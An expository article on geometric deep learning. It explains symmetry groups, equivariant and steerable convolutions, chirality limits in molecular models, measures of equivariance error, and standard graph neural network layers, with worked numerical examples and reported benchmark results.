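# Geometric deep learning: building neural networks around symmetry, graphs and curved spaces, and testing how they hold up under change

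## Symmetry, graphs and the kinds of change a network can meet

Geometric deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which designers build the symmetries of the data into a neural network. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Ordinarily training has to find every regularity in the data, but the designer of a geometric network builds some of them in beforehand. For example, a molecule has the same energy whichever way it faces, so the designer structures the network to predict the same energy for every orientation, whatever the weights.

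The term "geometric deep learning" has a narrow sense and a broad one. Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues (2016), in *Geometric deep learning*, used it for attempts to extend deep networks from grid-like data, such as images and sound, to graphs and curved surfaces. The Gradient's *Towards Geometric Deep Learning* applies it to any approach that starts from symmetry and invariance, including ordinary image networks. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein (2025), in *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, draw on both senses. They define the field by its non-Euclidean data and describe its method as analysing networks through the symmetries they use.

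### Why something must be known in advance

Suppose that a learner has to estimate an unknown function f of d variables, and knows only that f does not change too fast, meaning that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖ for any two inputs. *Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple construction to show how little this helps. It divides the space into its 2^d quadrants and puts a small bump in each, pointing up or down at random. The direction of one bump carries no information about the others, so the learner needs an example from most of the quadrants. There are four quadrants with two variables and about a million with twenty. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 variables and therefore 2^3072 quadrants, a number with 925 digits. Reaching an error of ε generally takes on the order of ε^(−d) examples. This is the curse of dimensionality, and assuming a smoother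 function does not remove it unless the smoothness grows in proportion to d, which is unrealistic.

Yet networks learn to classify images from far fewer examples than that. The functions that matter in practice must therefore have special structure, and symmetry is one way to describe it.

### Groups, orbits and the two kinds of symmetric function

An equilateral triangle has six symmetries: leaving it alone, rotating it by 120 or 240 degrees, and reflecting it in one of three axes. Doing one symmetry after another gives a symmetry from the same list, and each has an inverse that undoes it. A *group* is any set with a rule for composing two members to give a member of the set, where the grouping of a chain of compositions does not matter, there is an identity that does nothing, and every member has an inverse. The order of composition may matter, since rotating the triangle by 120 degrees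 and then reflecting it gives a different result from doing the reflection first.

A *group action* connects the abstract group to data. It assigns a point g·u to each group member g and each point u, so that g·(h·u) = (gh)·u. An action on points also gives an action on images. If x(u) is the colour of image x at point u, then the transformed image is (g·x)(u) = x(g⁻¹·u), so u takes its colour from the point that g moves to u. The *orbit* of x is the set of all images g·x that the group can produce from x.

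A function f is *invariant* if f(g·x) = f(x) for every g and x. It is *equivariant* if f(g·x) = g·f(x), where the g on the right acts on outputs. A network that decides whether a photograph contains a cat should be invariant under shifts, while one that marks the cat's pixels should be equivariant, since the marks should move with the cat.

A layer that adds to each pixel the value of its left neighbour turns a row of four pixels joined into a ring, x = (3, 1, 0, 0), into (3, 4, 1, 0). Shifting the input one place to the right, to (0, 3, 1, 0), also shifts the output one place to the right, to (0, 3, 4, 1), so the layer is equivariant. The largest output is 4 in both cases, so taking the maximum at the end gives an invariant function.

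Graphs have a different symmetry, because their nodes can be numbered in any order. A *graph* is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. Its *adjacency matrix* A has a 1 in row u and column v if an edge joins u and v, and a 0 otherwise. Writing the matrix requires numbering the nodes, but the order is arbitrary. A path of three nodes, with edges 1–2 and 2–3, has the rows 010, 101 and 010. Swapping the names of nodes 1 and 2 changes the rows to 011, 100 and 100, but the graph is the same. If P is the matrix that carries out the renumbering, the new adjacency matrix is PAPᵀ and the node features X become PX. Suppose each node has the value 1 and adds up its neighbours' values. The results are (1, 2, 1) under the old numbering and (2, 1, 1) under the new one, so they are reordered in the same way as the nodes, which is equivariance. Their total is 4 under both numberings, which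 is invariance. A graph of ten nodes has 10! = 3,628,800 numberings, and an invariant network gives the same output for all of them.

A *manifold* is a space that looks flat near every point, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. Computer graphics treats the surface of a three-dimensional object as a manifold. Two poses of a hand count as the same surface if a map between them preserves distances measured along the surface.

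The task determines which transformations count as symmetries. A photograph of a chair still shows a chair when turned upside down, but a 6 becomes a 9. Bronstein and colleagues note that a tissue sample may lie either way up under the microscope, so its reflection is equally valid, whereas a mirrored road sign may mean something else. A network built around the wrong symmetry group will make errors that more training data cannot correct.

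With the right group, how much does the learner gain? *Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, a draft chapter of the textbook that has grown out of the 2021 book, works this out by averaging. Let f* be the true function, which is invariant, and let Sf be the function that replaces f by its average over each orbit. If the data themselves are equally likely in all their transformed versions, the squared error splits in two:

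‖f − f*‖² = ‖f − Sf‖² + ‖Sf − f*‖².

Averaging removes the error term ‖f − Sf‖², so it never increases the error. For a finite group with |G| members, it makes n examples worth roughly |G|·n, so with the group of four quarter turns, 1,000 images are worth about 4,000. For continuous motions, the gain is a reduction in dimension. The chapter puts this reduction at no more than six dimensions for images in the plane, which have thousands or millions of pixels. Symmetry alone therefore does not break the curse of dimensionality. Breaking it also requires two further assumptions: that small distortions matter little, and that a task splits into local pieces at several scales.

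The designer also cannot simply ask for more symmetry. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning*, another of the draft chapters, notes that swapping any two inputs with the same label is also a symmetry of the labelling. Someone who knew all such symmetries would need only one labelled example per class, but to know them all they would already have to know which inputs share a label.

### From Klein's programme to a common blueprint

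The idea of sorting things by their symmetries comes from geometry. By the later nineteenth century, mathematicians had several geometries but no clear account of how they were related. In 1872 Felix Klein, newly appointed at Erlangen, proposed defining each geometry by a group of transformations and studying what the group leaves unchanged. Euclidean geometry deals with lengths and angles because rotations and translations preserve them. Affine geometry has a larger group, which preserves parallel lines but not angles.

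*Introduction*, the textbook's draft opening chapter, credits Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert with bringing groups into machine learning in 1969, through a theorem on invariant networks that they used to prove what simple networks could not learn. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980 applied the same local detector at every position of an image, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits on envelopes. Work on graphs went on separately. Marco Gori, Franco Scarselli and colleagues in Siena coined the term "graph neural network" in papers of 2005 and 2008. Their network updated the state of each node repeatedly until the states settled. Alessio Micheli's 2009 network used a fixed sequence of layers instead, which is closer to present practice. According to Bronstein and colleagues, whose 2016 survey popularized the name "geometric deep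 learning", Scarselli's proposal went almost unnoticed for years.

The 2021 book by Bronstein, Joan Bruna, Taco Cohen and Petar Veličković was modelled on Klein's programme and aimed to derive the known architectures from their symmetries. (The *GDL Book* website has draft chapters of the successor textbook and lists the final version as due from MIT Press in 2026.) *Introduction* acknowledges that the emphasis on symmetry is partly hindsight, and that designers gave the principle little credit when convolutional networks first succeeded. The scheme is therefore better at organising these successes than at explaining how people arrived at them.

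The book's *blueprint* composes four kinds of step:

f = A ∘ σ_J ∘ B_J ∘ P_(J−1) ∘ … ∘ P₁ ∘ σ₁ ∘ B₁, read from right to left.

Each B is a linear equivariant layer with trainable weights. Each σ is a nonlinear function that acts on every position separately, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each P is a local pooling step that merges neighbouring positions into a coarser version of the domain. A is an invariant readout, such as a sum or maximum over all positions.

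The nonlinearity σ is needed because a function f that is both linear and invariant depends on x only through the average of all its transformed versions. Invariance makes f(x) equal to the average of f(g·x) over the group, and linearity allows the average to move inside f. For images under shifts, that average is the mean colour of the picture. Equivariant layers avoid this collapse because they retain position, which only the final readout discards. Applying σ in the same way at every position commutes with moving the positions around, so σ preserves equivariance, and a stack of equivariant steps remains equivariant.

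The book also asks for layers that are local, meaning that each output depends on a small neighbourhood of the input. Stacking them, with pooling in between, lets later layers draw on larger regions. The draft textbook sorts architectures by domain and group in this way:

| Architecture | Domain | Symmetry group |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Grid | Translations |
| Spherical convolutional network | Sphere | Rotations |
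| Mesh network | Curved surface | Distance-preserving maps, changes of local frame |
| Graph network | Graph | Permutations of the nodes |
| Network for atoms in space | Graph with coordinates | Permutations, with rotations, reflections and translations |
| Transformer | Complete graph | Permutations of the items |

In a convolutional network, B is a convolution, which applies one small filter at every position, as in the ring of four pixels above. Convolutions are the only linear maps on such a ring that commute with shifts. In a graph network, B and σ together make up message passing, in which each node updates its state from a combination of its neighbours' states. This combination must not depend on the order of the neighbours, and the sum over neighbours in the three-node path is the simplest case. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can be treated as a graph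 network in which every item is a neighbour of every other and the network computes each neighbour's weight from the data. Words have an order, so language models usually supply it as part of the input.

The 2021 book names five domains, its "5 Gs": grids, groups, graphs, geodesics (curved surfaces with a notion of distance) and gauges (local frames of reference, whose choice can vary from point to point). The draft textbook replaces geodesics with geometric graphs, whose nodes have positions in space.

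### Four kinds of change

A guarantee that comes from the architecture covers only exact symmetry transformations. The equation f(g·x) = f(x) makes f constant on each orbit, but it doesn't constrain how much f can differ between orbits, however close they are. For example, a function that returns 0 if a graph has an even number of edges and 1 if the number is odd is invariant under renumbering the nodes, yet adding or deleting any single edge changes its output.

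Renumbering a graph is an *exact symmetry transformation*. Shifting an image is also exact if whatever leaves on one side re-enters on the other, as on the ring of pixels, and Bronstein and colleagues assume that it does. But a photograph taken with the camera turned slightly loses a strip at one edge and gains new scenery at the opposite edge, so it does not lie strictly in the orbit of the original.

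A *small deformation* is a change near a symmetry but outside the group, such as a slight stretch of an image or a face that begins to smile. It is tempting to enlarge the group until it includes these changes, but small deformations do not form a group. Many small stretches in a row make a large one, and closure would force the network to ignore that too. The 2021 book therefore asks for a bound instead of an equality:

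‖f(τ·x) − f(x)‖ ≤ C · c(τ) · ‖x‖,

where τ is the deformation, c(τ) measures how far τ is from the nearest exact symmetry, and C is a constant. When τ belongs to the group, c(τ) = 0 and the bound reduces to invariance. A second version of the bound covers changes to the domain, and measures the distance between two graphs by, for example, the cost of the edits that turn one into the other.

Exact invariance does not imply this bound. The Fourier transform writes a signal as a sum of pure oscillations, and shifting the signal changes their timing but not their strengths. Stretching a 1,000 hertz tone by one per cent, however, lowers its frequency to about 990 hertz, and if the tone is only a few hertz wide, the old and new spectra hardly overlap. Even the slightest stretch does this to tones that are high and narrow enough. Wavelets, which are short oscillations at many scales, are more stable.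 Their response to a deformation of size ε departs from exact equivariance by an amount proportional to ε. The 2016 survey notes that networks with suitable wavelet filters had been proved stable, but that no rigorous proof covered convolutional networks with general local filters.

A *hostile edit* is a change that an adversary chooses to make the model fail. The *perturbation budget* is the largest change the adversary may make. On a graph with 5,000 edges, a budget of five per cent allows 250 additions or deletions. An *evasion attack* alters the input to a trained model, while a *poisoning attack* alters the training data before the model learns from it. A hostile edit may be no larger than a harmless deformation, but the adversary can search for the worst one. A graph of 1,000 nodes has 499,500 pairs of nodes, and about 125 billion ways of changing two of them. A model that withstands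 nearly all of these changes still fails if the adversary finds one that works. Some edits should change the output. Deleting an edge from the three-node path disconnects it, so a network that predicts whether a graph is connected should change its answer.

In a *structural shift*, the test graphs differ from the training graphs in size, number of neighbours per node, pattern of connections or origin, without an adversary having altered them. The three-node path gave a total of 4 when each node added up its neighbours' values, and a path of 300 nodes gives 598. Renumbering the nodes changes neither total, but a later layer trained on inputs around 4 now receives one about 150 times as large. Averaging over the nodes instead of adding gives 1.33 and 1.99, but discards the size of the graph, which a model needs to predict a molecule's total energy.

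## Choosing a symmetry group and building a layer that respects it

The guarantee covers only the transformations in the group, so the designer has to decide which ones to include. The usual way is to list the transformations an input might undergo and work out how each affects the correct answer. If the answer stays the same, the network should be invariant to that transformation. If the answer changes by a known rule, as a building's outline turns with the satellite image, the network should be equivariant, and the designer has to build that rule into it. A transformation that changes the answer in any other way has to be left out of the group.

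The chosen transformations must also form a group, so including one can require including others. A handwritten 6 is still a 6 after a ten-degree turn but not after a half turn. Any group that contains the ten-degree turn also contains the half turn, because eighteen ten-degree turns make a half turn. The designer must either accept both or leave rotations out and rely on training to handle the small ones.

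Some natural transformations have no inverse. Objects in a photograph grow and shrink separately as they approach the camera or move away, and once one covers another, no rescaling brings back the hidden part. In *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer*, Rahman, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore replace real rescaling with a group of invertible maps. In one dimension, the group consists of all continuous, strictly increasing maps of the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself. For example, the map that sends 0.5 to 0.8 and is linear on either side stretches the left half by a factor of 1.6 and squeezes the right half to 0.4 of its width. Its inverse sends 0.8 back to 0.5. The equivariance guarantee then applies to these maps, but only approximately to real objects. Rahman and colleagues reserve the word "equivariance" for the exact equation and call anything weaker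 "consistency".

Finally, the designer should check the list against the data by transforming some labelled examples and asking whether the results could occur and what their labels would be. The answers may depend on scale. For example, photographs of dogs are nearly always upright, but the short edges in a dog's fur run in every direction.

### Matching a filter at every group element

As an ordinary convolutional layer slides its filter across the image, it multiplies the filter's values by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products, so a large sum means that the patch resembles the filter. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, replaced the slide by an arbitrary transformation g:

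[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y).

Here f is the image, ψ is the filter, y runs over the pixels, and ψ(g⁻¹y) is the filter after g has moved it. This operation is *group convolution* (strictly a correlation, but the field uses the two words loosely). Its output has one number for each member of the group. If the group consists of shifts and quarter turns, each pixel gets four numbers, one for each orientation of the filter. The next layer therefore receives a function on the group. Its filters have to be functions on the group too, and the sum runs over group members h instead of pixels:

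[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_h f(h) ψ(g⁻¹h).

A signal on the group of four quarter turns, without shifts, has four values, such as the strength of an edge at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. In this example, the signal is (1, 0, 2, 0) and the filter is (1, −1, 0, 0).

| Turn of the filter | Filter after the turn | Match with (1, 0, 2, 0) | Match with (0, 1, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 | −1 |
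| 90° | (0, 1, −1, 0) | −2 | 1 |
| 180° | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 2 | −2 |
| 270° | (−1, 0, 0, 1) | −1 | 2 |

Turning the input by 90 degrees moves each value one place along, which gives (0, 1, 0, 2). The output also moves one place along, from (1, −2, 2, −1) to (−1, 1, −2, 2). The largest output is 2 both times, so taking the maximum gives an invariant.

The same thing happens for any group and any filter. If u transforms the signal, the layer computes Σ_h f(u⁻¹h) ψ(g⁻¹h). Replacing h with uh only reorders the terms, because multiplying every member of a group by u gives the same members again. The sum becomes Σ_h f(h) ψ(g⁻¹uh), which is the original output at u⁻¹g, so the layer's output is also transformed by u.

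A program can do all this with ordinary convolutions. It makes a rotated copy of each filter for every orientation, stacks the copies and convolves the image with the whole stack. When a vertical edge turns, the response moves to another copy in the stack. A single filter for vertical edges would stop responding, so it is not equivariant under rotation.

Keeping this information about orientation until the end of the network improves accuracy. On a standard set of randomly rotated handwritten digits, Cohen and Welling measured an error of 5.03 per cent for an ordinary network and 2.28 per cent for one with quarter turns built in. A third network, which took the maximum over the four orientations after every layer, had an error of 3.21 per cent. It is just as invariant as the second, but a layer that receives only maxima cannot detect whether two strokes are at the correct angle to each other.

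### When convolution is the only choice

Under fairly mild conditions, every equivariant linear layer is a group convolution. The group of four quarter turns shows why. A linear layer from four values, one for each rotation, to four values has 16 weights. If the layer commutes with a quarter turn, the weight from position h to position g must equal the weight from h + 1 to g + 1, with positions counted modulo 4. Each weight then depends only on h − g, which leaves four free weights that form the filter.

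Kondor and Trivedi (2018), in *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks*, proved that for any compact group, a network is equivariant if and only if all its linear maps are group convolutions. Their form of convolution is general enough to cover spaces such as the sphere, where many rotations leave a given point fixed. Compactness roughly means that the group does not extend to infinity. Rotations are compact and shifts of an endless plane are not, although Kondor and Trivedi note that handling the plane takes only small modifications. The result requires each layer to be a linear map followed by a nonlinear function that acts on each position separately. The group must also be able to carry any position in a layer to any other. The entries of an adjacency matrix fail this condition because renumbering the nodes never moves a diagonal entry off the diagonal,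 so a designer has to treat the diagonal and the rest as two separate spaces.

"Equivariant" here means that every layer's output transforms in step with the input. The theorem therefore does not rule out networks that are invariant only from end to end, such as an ordinary network behind a canonicalisation step. It also assumes that the group moves values from place to place without changing them. *A General Theory of Equivariant CNNs on Homogeneous Spaces* (2018) drops that assumption, and Esteves (2020), in *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks*, presents that paper's theory as a generalisation of Kondor and Trivedi's result.

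### Steerable filters for continuous rotations

A network can keep a separate copy of a filter for each of four or sixteen orientations, but not for every possible angle. For images, *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (Weiler and Cesa, 2019) describes the alternative of letting the features themselves rotate. When a wind map rotates, for example, each arrow moves to a new place and also points in a new direction. In general, the features at a point form a list of numbers, and a rotation g multiplies the list by a matrix ρ(g). These matrices must satisfy ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h), and together they are called a *representation* of the group. For a grey-scale image, ρ(g) is always 1 because brightness has no direction. For arrows, ρ(g) is the rotation itself.

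The designer chooses a representation for the input and one for the output of each layer. The layer is equivariant if its kernel k, the filter that turns one into the other, obeys

k(gx) = ρ_out(g) k(x) ρ_in(g)⁻¹

for every rotation g and every point x. Once the kernel has a value at one point of a circle around its centre, this equation fixes it on the rest of the circle. Training can then adjust how the kernel varies with distance, but has little freedom over how it varies with angle.

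A kernel that turns brightness values into arrows must satisfy k(gx) = g·k(x). The simplest one assigns each neighbouring pixel an arrow pointing from the centre to that pixel. If the pixel to the right has the value 3, the one above has 1, and the other two neighbours have 0, the output is 3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) = (3, 1). Rotating the image a quarter turn anticlockwise moves the 3 to the top and the 1 to the left, so the output becomes 3·(0, 1) + 1·(−1, 0) = (−1, 3), which is the original arrow rotated by the same quarter turn.

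When a layer's input and output are both brightness values, the constraint is k(gx) = k(x), so the kernel must be constant on circles around its centre and cannot respond to the direction of an edge. Weiler and Cesa built a network using only such kernels, and its error on rotated digits was 5.21 per cent, compared with 2.87 per cent for an ordinary network.

More elaborate features split into blocks. When the input rotates, each block rotates by a whole-number multiple of the same angle, and that multiple is the block's *frequency*. Brightness has frequency 0 and an arrow has frequency 1. A kernel that maps a block of frequency n to one of frequency m can contain only angular waves with |m − n| or m + n cycles around the circle. The program computes these waves in advance, and training sets how much of each to use.

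The nonlinear step needs more care than before. Replacing negative numbers with zero leaves the arrow (1, 1) unchanged, but if the arrow is first rotated a quarter turn to (−1, 1), it becomes (0, 1), which is shorter and points in a different direction. Steerable networks instead rescale an arrow's length without changing its direction. This is exact for every angle, but in Weiler and Cesa's experiments on rotated digits, their best network for continuous rotations had an error of 1.01 per cent, compared with 0.80 per cent for one with filters at twelve fixed angles.

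### Groups that are too large or too small

Weiler and Cesa also trained networks with different groups on three versions of the digits. Every network had about the same number of weights and was trained on 12,000 images. The test errors, in per cent, show how much accuracy drops when the group doesn't match the data.

| Symmetry built in | Rotated and reflected digits | Rotated digits | Upright digits |
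|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.53 | 2.87 | 0.91 |
| 4 rotations | 2.40 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 16 rotations | 1.93 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 16 rotations with reflections | 1.62 | 1.65 | 1.68 |

The left-hand column shows that errors increase when the group is too small. All the networks were trained on rotated and reflected copies (data augmentation), but those with less symmetry built in had more left to learn and made more errors. The bottom row shows the effect of too large a group. That network discards information about reflections and nearly all rotations, so it gets almost the same information from all three sets and doesn't benefit when the digits are upright. Its error on upright digits is nearly twice that of the ordinary network.

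A network that is invariant under half turns must give a 6 and its upside-down copy the same label. On the upright digits, the network with three rotations, none of them a half turn, had an error of 0.80 per cent, compared with 0.99 per cent for the network with four. The increase is small because an upside-down handwritten 6 rarely matches a handwritten 9 pixel for pixel, so the network can still use the differences to tell them apart. It could not do so with printed digits in a typeface where the two match exactly.

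A designer can often get the benefit of a large group without this loss. Weiler and Cesa kept 16 rotations and reflections in the first five layers and dropped the constraint in later ones. The error on upright digits fell to 0.68 per cent, compared with 0.82 per cent for the same design without rotations or reflections. Strokes and edges occur in all orientations, even though whole digits do not. The same fact probably explains Cohen and Welling's result on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of mostly upright objects. Building quarter turns and reflections into a 44-layer network cut its error from 9.45 to 6.46 per cent, and from 5.61 to 4.94 per cent when training included flipped and shifted copies.

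A symmetry group that is too large can make a chemistry task impossible. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, and no rotation turns one into the other. Chemists label the two arrangements R and S, and the forms can differ in toxicity or in how strongly they bind to a protein. *E(3)-equivariant models cannot learn chirality* (2024) points out that reflection preserves all distances and angles between atoms, so a network that receives only these gives both forms the same output. *GSF-χ* (2026) quantifies the resulting error. If a property is y for one form and −y for the other, and the network predicts c for both, its mean squared error is c² + y². With values of 3 and −3, the best common prediction is 0, and the error is 9 however much data there is.

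In *Chi-Geometry*, Weaver and Lupo Pasini (2025) tested whether networks could distinguish the mirror-image forms R and S in artificial molecules with random atoms and positions. Two reflection-invariant networks, DimeNet++ and an SE(3)-Transformer, did no better than chance. DimeNet++ had scored 65.7 per cent on an earlier benchmark. A network that cannot represent the distinction should not reach that score, and Weaver and Lupo Pasini attribute it to stray correlations in the older data. A score higher than a network's symmetry permits is therefore a reason to inspect the dataset.

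A network can tell mirror-image molecules apart without a smaller symmetry group, because a reflection-equivariant network can carry a quantity that changes sign under reflection. The title of the 2024 paper is therefore broader than its argument. *Learning Molecular Chirality via Chiral Determinant Kernels* (2026) uses such a quantity, the signed volume spanned by three arrows between atoms. For the arrows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the volume is 1. Rotation leaves it at 1, and reflecting the first axis makes it −1. The reflection-equivariant network that Weaver and Lupo Pasini tested with its original connections learned the labels when the deciding atoms were next to the centre. Reflection changes the answer by a known rule, swapping R and S, so it is a mistake to treat it as leaving the answer unchanged. A plain message-passing network with no built-in reflection symmetry also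 scored at chance, so removing the constraint altogether did not help.

### How pixels, strides and borders break the symmetry

Even with the right group, a layer that is equivariant in theory may not be exactly equivariant when implemented. A square grid of pixels coincides with itself only after quarter turns and certain reflections. Any other rotation requires interpolating between pixels, which makes the equivariance approximate.

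Sampling a filter on the grid can also change its apparent frequency. At the four nearest neighbours of a pixel, cos 3φ, a wave with three cycles around the circle, has the values 1, 0, −1, 0, and so does cos φ, a wave with one cycle. After sampling, the layer would treat the faster wave as the slower one and rotate its output at the wrong rate. Weiler and Cesa prevent this *aliasing* by removing fast waves from small circles, which have too few pixels to represent them.

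Striding, which keeps only every second output to save computation, breaks the symmetry more obviously. In the example with quarter turns, keeping the first and third outputs reduces (1, −2, 2, −1) to (1, 2), whose maximum is 2. The turned signal's outputs, (−1, 1, −2, 2), reduce to (−1, −2), whose maximum is −1, so the maximum is no longer invariant to quarter turns. It is still invariant to half turns, which move the outputs by two places. In general, a strided layer remains equivariant only under the subgroup that matches the stride.

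Borders are a third source of error. Most programs pad the image with zeros. If a row of pixels is 3, 3, 3, 3, a filter that subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from it gives 0, 0, 0, 3. The final 3 marks the edge of the frame, which stays in place when the picture moves. Later layers can compute absolute position from such values, which a shift-equivariant network should not be able to do.

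### Measuring the error that remains

The simplest measure transforms the input, transforms the output, and compares the two routes:

error = |f(g·x) − g·f(x)|, averaged over positions and images.

*REViT-v2* (2026), which describes an image transformer with rotations and reflections built in, applies this measure to a network with random, untrained weights, so any error must come from the design. Measuring after the first layer and again just before the classifier helps locate the source. For a quarter turn of a square image, an exactly equivariant layer should leave only rounding error. A larger error points to the stride, the border handling or a programming mistake.

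This error depends on scale, since dividing all the weights of a linear layer by 100 also divides the error by 100. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) avoids the problem by dividing the error by the sizes of the weights and the input. Without a correction like this, a comparison between two networks may reflect only the scale of their outputs.

A single group element g may also be unrepresentative. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) averages over the whole group and measures how far the outputs are from their correctly transforming part. For an invariant quantity, that part is the mean output over the input's orbit. If a network predicts 10, 12, 10 and 12 for the four quarter turns of an input, the mean is 11 and the error is 1. The result does not depend on the input's original orientation.

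*Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) connects this spread to accuracy. With squared error, the total loss equals the error of the averaged prediction plus the variance over the transformations. If the true value in the example is 10, the four squared errors are 0, 4, 0 and 4, with a mean of 2. The averaged prediction accounts for (11 − 10)² = 1, and the variance for the other 1. Perfect symmetry would remove the variance and so halve the loss. If the variance made up only one per cent of a network's loss, removing it with a symmetric architecture would improve accuracy little.

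For continuous groups, *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measures the error locally, as the rate at which it grows when the transformation moves away from the identity. By the chain rule, this rate splits into contributions from individual layers, which shows where a network loses its symmetry. The derivative describes only very small transformations, so a low value at one image is weak evidence that the error stays low under a 90-degree rotation.

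Hidden layers of ordinary networks are harder to deal with, because nobody has specified how their features should transform. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) uses mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one quantity from another. If the features of an image and those of its transformed copy determine each other completely, an invertible map connects them, and the method does not require specifying that map. The test is weak, though, because a layer that scrambled the pixels without losing any information would also pass. Its features determine the image, and the image determines the features of the transformed copy.

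Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, use a stricter test that requires the map from the original features to the transformed ones to be linear. Their equivariance score is high if a linear map recovers the transformed features, and their invariance score is high only if that map also barely changes the features. When they checked the method by applying shifts, rotations and rescalings directly to a layer's features, the equivariance score stayed above 0.85, while for random features it was near zero. In ResNet-18, a common image network with no built-in handling of rotations, equivariance to slight rotations, shifts and rescalings was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Training on transformed copies of the images raised the equivariance of the deeper layers from about 0.45 to 0.62.

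## Building a network for graphs and checking what it can represent

An image has a grid across which a filter can slide, but the nodes of a graph have no common layout and differ in how many neighbours they have. A graph network therefore runs the same small computation at every node. Each node v has a *state* h_v, a list of numbers that starts out as the node's features. One layer of message passing updates all the states in three steps:

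- **Message:** each neighbour u of v sends m_(u→v) = M(h_v, h_u).
- **Aggregation:** v combines the messages into a_v, by taking their sum, mean or maximum.
- **Update:** the new state of v is U(h_v, a_v).

M and U have trainable weights, which all nodes share. Bahi (2026) notes in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that this sharing lets one trained model run on graphs of any size or shape.

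Suppose the nodes of the three-node path have the values 1, 4 and 2. The message is twice the neighbour's value, the aggregation is a sum, and the update subtracts the node's own value. The middle node receives 2 and 4, adds them to get 6, and ends with 6 − 4 = 2. The end nodes each receive 8 and end with 8 − 1 = 7 and 8 − 2 = 6. The layer turns (1, 4, 2) into (7, 2, 6). Swapping the names of nodes 1 and 2 also swaps their outputs, as it did when each node added up its neighbours' values.

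This works for any weights, because renumbering the graph changes the numbers of a node's neighbours but not the collection of messages they send. The sum of 2 and 4 is 6, their mean is 3 and their maximum is 4, in either order. Since M and U are the same everywhere, each node gets the same new state as before, under its new number. A layer that subtracted the second neighbour's message from the first neighbour's would not be equivariant, because "first" and "second" depend on the numbering.

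### From spectral filters to four standard layers

Convolutional networks for graphs began in signal processing. The *Laplacian* of a graph is the matrix L = D − A, where A is the adjacency matrix and D has each node's number of neighbours on its diagonal. The eigenvectors of L play the role that pure oscillations play for sound. The larger an eigenvector's eigenvalue λ, the more it varies between neighbours. A *spectral filter* splits a signal into components along these eigenvectors, multiplies each component by a factor that depends on λ, and adds the results.

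For the three-node path, the eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1), with eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3. The signal (1, 0, 0) is a third of the first eigenvector plus half of the second plus a sixth of the third. A filter that multiplies each part by 1 − λ/3, where λ is its eigenvalue, keeps the constant part, reduces the second to two thirds and removes the third, which varies fastest. The result is (0.67, 0.33, 0). Message passing gives the same result without eigenvectors if each node adds to its value a third of the difference between each neighbour's value and its own.

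The spectral networks of Bruna and colleagues (2014) needed the eigenvectors themselves, which are expensive to compute for a large graph and differ from one graph to another. Defferrard, Bresson and Vandergheynst (2016) allowed only factors that are polynomials in λ. A polynomial of degree K takes K rounds of exchange between neighbours, and a program can apply it to any graph, although its output may not be stable when the graph changes. Kipf and Welling (2017) reduced K to 1 and simplified the result to the *graph convolutional network*, or GCN:

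H′ = σ(ÃHW), where Ã = (D + I)^(−1/2) (A + I) (D + I)^(−1/2).

Each row of H is one node's state, W holds the trainable weights, and σ is the nonlinearity. Adding the identity matrix I gives each node a *self-loop*, an edge to itself, so that it keeps part of its own state. A message from u to v has the weight 1/√((d_u + 1)(d_v + 1)), where d_u is the number of u's neighbours. A neighbour with 99 neighbours therefore has a fifth of the weight of one with three. The GCN is simple and needs little compute, and its weighting keeps nodes with many neighbours from dominating the others. However, the graph alone determines these weights, so training cannot give an informative neighbour more weight.

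Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017) designed *GraphSAGE* for graphs too large to process whole. It draws a random sample of each node's neighbours, aggregates their states, for example by a mean, and joins the result to the node's own state. With ten samples at each of two layers, computing one node's output involves at most 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 nodes, even if the node has a million neighbours. Random sampling can make two runs give different outputs, so equivariance holds only on average over the samples.

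The *graph attention network* of Veličković and colleagues (2018) scores each of a node's neighbours using the states of the node and that neighbour, then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, two neighbours with scores of 1 and 0 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. This suits graphs in which some neighbours are irrelevant, but requires extra computation. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2022) found that the original formula ranks possible neighbours in the same order for every node, and they corrected this by moving the nonlinearity.

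The *graph isomorphism network*, or GIN, of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2019) adds up the neighbours' states and passes the total through a small network:

h_v′ = MLP((1 + ε)h_v + Σ_u h_u).

Here MLP is an ordinary network of a few layers, and the number ε lets the MLP distinguish the node's own state from its neighbours' states. The sum keeps information that the other aggregations lose, as these four collections of neighbours show.

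| Neighbours' values | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

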